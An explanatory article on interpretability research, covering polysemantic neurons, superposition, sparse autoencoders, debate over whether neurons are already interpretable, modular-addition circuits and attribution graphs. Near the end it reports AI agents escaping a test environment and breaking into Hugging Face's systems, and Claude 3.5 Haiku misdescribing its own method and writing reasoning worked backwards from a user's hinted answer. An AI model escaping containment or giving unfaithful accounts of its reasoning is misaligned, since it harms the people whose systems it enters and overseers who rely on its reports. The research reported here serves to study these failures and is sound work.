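InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One of its neurons, number 55 in a layer called 4e, responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This neuron became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features that seem unrelated.

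Neuron 4e:55 drew attention because it obstructs the most direct way of making a network less opaque. That method is to find out what each neuron responds to and then trace how the neurons combine. It works well for some parts of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the journal Distill, describes neurons that respond to curves at particular angles and have no meaningful second function. When one of them activates strongly, a researcher can conclude that the picture contains a curve. But a strong activation in 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car, and a large weight from it to a later neuron doesn't show which of the two the later neuron uses.

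Researchers have two main ways to find out what a neuron responds to. They can collect the photographs that activate it most, or they can use feature visualization, which starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the neuron's activation. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the visualizations of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as showing cat faces, cat legs and car fronts.

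AISafety.info concludes that the neuron happened to acquire two unrelated features. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, considers whether the neuron instead detects sleekness, which cats and cars might share. If so, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but the explainer reports that researchers who ran this kind of experiment found only cats and cars.

### Five features in two dimensions

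Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, another LessWrong post, warns against equating them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both activations, and the other raises the first activation and lowers the second. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features' directions are at right angles, so anyone who knows the directions can read each feature without interference from the other. Superposition requires more features than neurons, so some directions must overlap.

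In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a toy model to show when a network would accept this overlap. The toy network receives n numbers, one for each feature, and has to squeeze them into m activations, where m is smaller than n. It then tries to recover the original numbers:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the list of activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how strongly the activations point along each direction, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

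Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ sets how important feature i is.

A network that has to represent five features with two activations stores more of them as the features become rarer. If every feature is always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon.

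The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For neighbours in the pentagon it is cos 72° = 0.31, and for the other pairs it is cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels these false readings, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The table also shows what happens when two features are present.

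| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row the bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The network can bring it back to about 1 by lengthening every direction to 1.2 and using a bias of −0.45. The network fails in the last row, where features 1 and 3 are present but it misses both and reports feature 2, which lies between them.

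This failure matters more when features often occur together. If each of the five features is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more coincide in 81%. Sharing two dimensions is therefore worthwhile only when the features are rare.

The trade-off improves in larger networks, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016.

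Superposition would explain neurons like 4e:55. In the pentagon, the first neuron's activation is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31, depending on which feature is present, so it responds to all five features rather than representing a single one. Photographs rarely show a cat's face beside the front of a car, so InceptionV1 could use one neuron for both with little loss. But the toy model only shows that training can produce superposition. Its features are independent by design, whereas the features of photographs are related in many ways, and nobody has a list of them.

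### Recovering the directions

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions from the activations alone. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For a list of activations a, it computes

z = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Dz + d

and its training minimises

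‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The columns of D are the dictionary items, and each zᵢ is the amount of item i in the sum. E is the matrix of weights used to calculate those amounts, and c and d are biases. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large values of zᵢ, and raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer items.

The pentagon shows why the second term helps. When feature 2 is present, the activations are (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary containing the five true directions can produce these activations from item 2 alone, in an amount of 1, or from items 1 and 3, in amounts of 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the single item that corresponds to the feature.

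In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code or to descriptions of deception. Sparse autoencoders have also split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into parts that are easier to describe.

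### What the dictionaries leave out

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. A test at OpenAI suggests that models use some of what autoencoders miss. Researchers there trained an autoencoder with 16 million items on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the originals. Its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

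Even a very large dictionary can lack entries for things the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them.

The items also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B and varied only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the items in the resulting 131,000-item dictionaries matched. Two different dictionaries may both be useful, but if the items were the network's own units of computation, separate attempts to find them should agree much more often.

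Practical tests in 2025 were also disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests and found that classifiers using dictionary items did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw activations. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including ones with few examples or faulty labels, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. Unlike a classifier, however, a dictionary doesn't need labelled examples of what to detect, so it can reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

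Opinion on sparse autoencoders remained divided in 2026. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new version. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that a language model's computations can be described with as few neurons as dictionary items. If so, a dictionary's main advantage is that its items might be easier to interpret, which depends on neurons being hard to interpret.

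### The claim that the evidence was misread

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are not hard to interpret and that researchers can study them without untangling anything first. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models, and had helped produce the evidence now in dispute. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that introduced many researchers to superposition through the 2020 article *Zoom In*.

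Cammarata presents the new essay as an informal working hypothesis, but it had an unusually wide audience. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

On the new account, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, writes that it responds to things such as the narrow faces of foxes, flames, pointed car fronts and the spreading jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it. Cammarata blames the earlier reading on feature visualization. The training photographs include so many cats and dogs that a program that maximizes an activation tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron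 mainly detects. Gao explains that Cammarata therefore kept the program close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron.

The neuron also responds to foxes and water jets, which share the same property, and this is the kind of evidence called for in the LessWrong explainer. But "V shape" is a broad description, and someone who looks through enough pictures can usually find a shape that many of them share. A stricter test would be to choose new V-shaped and round objects in advance and predict the neuron's response to each. The description would also have to cover the cat legs in the older visualizations.

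The circuit from *Zoom In* appeared to show a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that the network stored the car feature in a combination of these neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, as both dogs and cars are in many photographs. This argument is stronger than the one about V shapes because it concerns what the network does with the activations, and other researchers can check it by following the weights.

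### A cleaner version of InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer seemed the most tangled. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata attributes this partly to an outdated design that made it hard for the later layers to learn well. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and size, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

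Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions responded to broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition caused the tangling, neurons in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

These experiments are good evidence that an image classifier doesn't have to be tangled, but weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because a network with a different design learns different neurons. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its late layers were still messy. Cammarata followed the least interpretable neurons through training and found that they had first responded to one thing and then come to respond to related things, a process the essay calls recursive generalization. In a language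 model, for instance, a neuron that first responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain doesn't prove that a neuron developed this way. Copies of the network saved during training can settle this by showing whether the steps happened in that order. Even if they did, someone who sees only the finished network may have trouble predicting the next thing that will activate the neuron. Recursive generalization would then better explain some opacity without removing it.

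In another experiment that Gao describes, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were easy to describe. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced about ten neurons for curves at different angles. This experiment is weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than the 48-fold reduction suggests, because curves occur in nearly every photograph and the toy model stores extra features only when they are rare. The small versions of the whole network are a better test because features such as cars are absent from most photographs.

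### Describing the neurons of a language model

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become. Cammarata also warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

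*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire with Cammarata as a co-author, gives more exact results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a component called the router chooses a few experts, while one shared expert is always active.

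Tigges and colleagues first asked whether a prediction depends on a few strong activations or on many weak ones. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This makes the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, less of a problem.

Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by role, meaning which earlier neurons cause them and which later ones use them. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

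Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though closely related text would have been a harder comparison. In a more difficult test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

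These results depend on the texts the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether descriptions would still work for nonsense, for patterns that a model has to learn within a single prompt, or for prompts designed to get round its safety training. People want to see inside these models in large part because they can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, and a description that fits ordinary text may fail in those situations.

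### What a neuron adds to the output

All the evidence about neuron 4e:55 concerns what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, instead examines what each neuron contributes to a model's answer.

A language model passes each token through many layers, which all read from and add to one running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron helps the model produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would find a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, and the neuron's automatically generated description doesn't mention the shared output, "John".

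Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's vector is fixed, so one that mixed two concepts would add both every time, even when only one fit the text. The rarity of such cases suggests that much apparent polysemanticity comes from looking only at a neuron's inputs. But a researcher who sees that the neuron has added "John" still has to find out which circumstances led to it.

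The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons even when a person can interpret each one.

The residual stream may still contain superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all of them write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the stream, where space is short, but not among the neurons. One reason is that small overlaps, if they occurred everywhere, would add noise to every computation. Linsefors limits this prediction to well-trained networks that are using most of their capacity. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need something like a dictionary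 to read the stream between them.

### The number of neurons behind one token

The result for 320 of 4,096 neurons came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

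| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every model family. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply. A person reading one short description per second would take about 79 hours to read about the 286,000 neurons behind a single token.

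inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any neurons from the shared expert. Counting that expert as well, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, although inneratom-ai could reach the same loss with 12% by ranking all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens that reached them. The researchers have not yet checked whether this is true of the model that Goodfire tested.

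These numbers show that a low percentage can be misleading, because models are becoming sparser as they grow while a full account of how they process one token is getting longer. Most neurons could still have one main job, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. The numbers also cover everything the model does with a token, and explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues developed a method for picking out the neurons that cause a given output.

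### Descriptions of parts and explanations of wholes

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that quotes several critics who doubt the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook.

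Potts's objection was fairer in October than it is now. The companion paper has since provided measurements for one language model, and Shone and Dunlap have used a different method to reach similar conclusions about another. The V shape and the 99 to 100% figure for the last layer still depend mainly on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as readable. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure for language models.

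Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% seem to contradict each other, but both could be right because they describe different things. Cammarata's figure is about whether a person can describe what a single neuron does, while Hilton's is about how much of the model's working people understand, including how the neurons produce an answer together. Someone might similarly know what every part of a machine is for and be unable to say how the machine works. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model's working is understood, so 0.01% is best read as an expert's judgement that very little is.

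Good descriptions of individual neurons are not always enough to explain a computation, because small errors accumulate. Suppose an answer depends on twenty neurons and each description correctly predicts its neuron 95% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty predictions will be right in only 36% of cases. An explanation also has to include the weights between the neurons, since the same twenty could produce a different answer if they were connected differently. In the small shape classifier, a person can write out both hidden units and all their connections on one page. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are, and thinks some readers have taken the essay's claims too far.

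The practical results so far fit this distinction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary items had also fallen short of such classifiers. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A researcher can use a neuron for detection or steering without knowing how the rest of the model works.

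Explaining what a model did over a long task is much harder. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which said in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complex environments. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and Henry points out that their 91-page report never mentions activations. They couldn't have examined any, because OpenAI didn't let them run the main model involved and said that its own researchers couldn't run it either. Even with access, they would have had at best descriptions of individual neurons, and no established method for using these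 to explain why the agents acted as they did. Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole computation in very small networks that learned a single task, such as addition.

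## Two networks that learned to add

The best-understood of these small networks adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered its method almost completely from its weights and activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, can also add. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, but researchers who traced its activations found that it had used a different one.

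### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. Each hour covers 30 degrees, which puts 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

A network can do the same sum with coordinates. The position at angle α has the coordinates cos α and sin α, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a summed angle:

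cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the result is the point (0, 1), at 90 degrees. The network can then score each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The candidate 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

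Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons then process it. This one had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 7 comes just before 8, or that the numbers form a circle.

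According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works in three steps:

1. The input weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle on several circles.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle.
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer.

For inputs a and b, the logit of candidate c is approximately a weighted sum of the terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with one term for each circle. The number k is the circle's frequency, and consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart on that circle.

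A single circle with a frequency of 1 would barely separate neighbouring answers, since the correct one would score 1 and the next 0.998. The network uses five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each puts the numbers in a different order. Only the correct answer can score 1 on any of them, because 113 is prime. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

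### Removing the key frequencies

The weights support this account. The output weights are almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of their size. A formula that uses only one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

Such patterns could still be by-products that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured the loss. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

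| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These tests are strong evidence because the network fails without the parts included in the explanation and does slightly better without the rest.

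The explanation also showed that the clock-like mechanism formed gradually, mostly before the sudden improvement in test results. The network showed grokking, which means that it memorised its training pairs early and only much later began to answer new pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the key frequencies, and again with everything except them. The mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the loss on new pairs didn't fall sharply until after about 9,400. By then the mechanism had largely formed, and training was removing the memorised answers.

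This level of detail took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one main circuit. Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to require automated methods.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), similar networks trained on addition modulo 59 appeared to use two different methods. One network, with ordinary attention, matched the clock account. The second network had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input, so it could not easily multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, as the clock method requires.

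Zhong and colleagues found that it averages them instead. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies inside the circle at 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and the midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on the same line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 4 have their own line, 15 degrees further round. The network can therefore find the sum from the line closest to the midpoint, or from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it.

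The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Pairs that are nearly opposite also have midpoints close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. The two methods therefore predict different scores for each candidate, with γ as the candidate's angle:

clock: cos(α + β − γ)

pizza: |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

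The extra factor is 0.97 for 7 + 8 but only 0.26 for 11 + 4, which also gives 3. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle, while a clock network should not.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula for 75%. With one circle, accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it was 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. Small changes in width or attention could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks used several methods in parallel.

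Two later papers dispute this division. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They took all the neurons that share a frequency and examined their inputs together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

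If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and the final comparison but wrong about part of the step in between. Their removal tests could not have revealed the mistake. Both methods use the same circles and end by comparing a summed angle with each candidate's, so removing the key frequencies would damage either. Networks that begin with the same disc may still process it differently afterwards, and the two types differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

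*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks have in common at a more abstract level and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer is in all the groups. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

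Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed a description of the method we compare. Two programs, for example, can use the same search procedure but store their data differently. Someone who wants to know why a network is unsure about 11 + 4 needs the more detailed description.

### How an attribution graph is built

Nobody can study a large language model by fitting formulas to its neurons one at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace how such a model produces one particular token. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active and how strongly each one influenced the others. They build it in six steps:

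1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from a small number of active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it imitates what the neurons compute rather than rewriting a single set of activations. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a replacement model.
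3. For one chosen prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention at the values it had in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original output for that prompt.
4. They calculate the influence of each feature on each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that connects them. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
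5. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of items to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of items can remain, which the researchers group and label by hand.
6. They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement may reach that output by a different route. Without the error terms, the replacement is also only a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest tokens. By comparison, Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with formulas without changing its accuracy.

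### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. (Part of this path is more precise, and Ameisen and colleagues count it as a third path.) The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

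The last-digit path performs addition modulo 10, so both networks use modular addition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it is only part of the method, since a last digit of 5 could also belong to 85 or 105.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The general pattern is more convincing, because suppressing the features on either the last-digit path or the rough-size path had little or no effect on the other.

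*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) shows that the model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. For example, the model uses it to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

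Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before. The reply is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9. But it describes the school method, in which the tens digit depends on the carried 1, and the rough size in the model hardly depends on the last-digit features.

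Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe their own method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing in this process requires its explanation to match the method its weights carry out.

The graph is less complete than the account of the small network. It doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and the error terms could hide further steps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The examples they published are successes, so they don't show that researchers can explain a typical answer as well as they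 can explain the answer 95.

### Whether a mechanism has one correct explanation

The dispute over clocks and pizzas raises a more general problem, which is that two explanations can both pass researchers' tests. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence could in principle single it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of networks meet this standard. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

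One such function is "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and combine the results. The two methods give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

Méloux and colleagues found that examining a network's internals often doesn't settle how it computes its answers. Researchers can start by finding a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. In the networks they studied, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for activations that respond to interventions as its steps would. Several algorithms passed this test for the same network, and one algorithm could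 match different parts of the network.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends the idea of a correct explanation by separating two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. The paper argues that each model has a unique explanation, which gives researchers something definite to look for.

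The two positions are compatible. Méloux and colleagues show that current tests can fail to single out one explanation, which doesn't rule out that one of them is correct. But defining the correct explanation doesn't help researchers find it, and uniqueness is easier to defend for a very detailed explanation than for a short one. When people leave out detail to make an explanation useful, the right details to omit can depend on its purpose.

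A single task may also need several explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes the model handles every example the same way. Circuits found with different versions of the same task often shared few connections, and a circuit from one version could be a poor account of another. Grouping the examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group gave several circuits that were more specific.

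Researchers can still make progress by looking for cases where rival explanations predict different results. The clock and pizza formulas make the same prediction for 7 + 8 but different predictions for 11 + 4, so the second sum is the better test. If an explanation has passed only tests that its rivals would also pass, it is risky to use it to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

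### Reasoning that a model writes down

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method only after it had answered. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input while generating the rest, but it may still misrepresent how the model reaches the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out on its own. When the prompt said that a person had got the answer 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to fit. When the problem needed the square root of 64 instead, the model calculated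 8 whatever the person had suggested. Both chains of thought looked like calculations, but only the one for the square root was. The researchers already suspected what they would find, though, and such a case would be harder to find without that suspicion.

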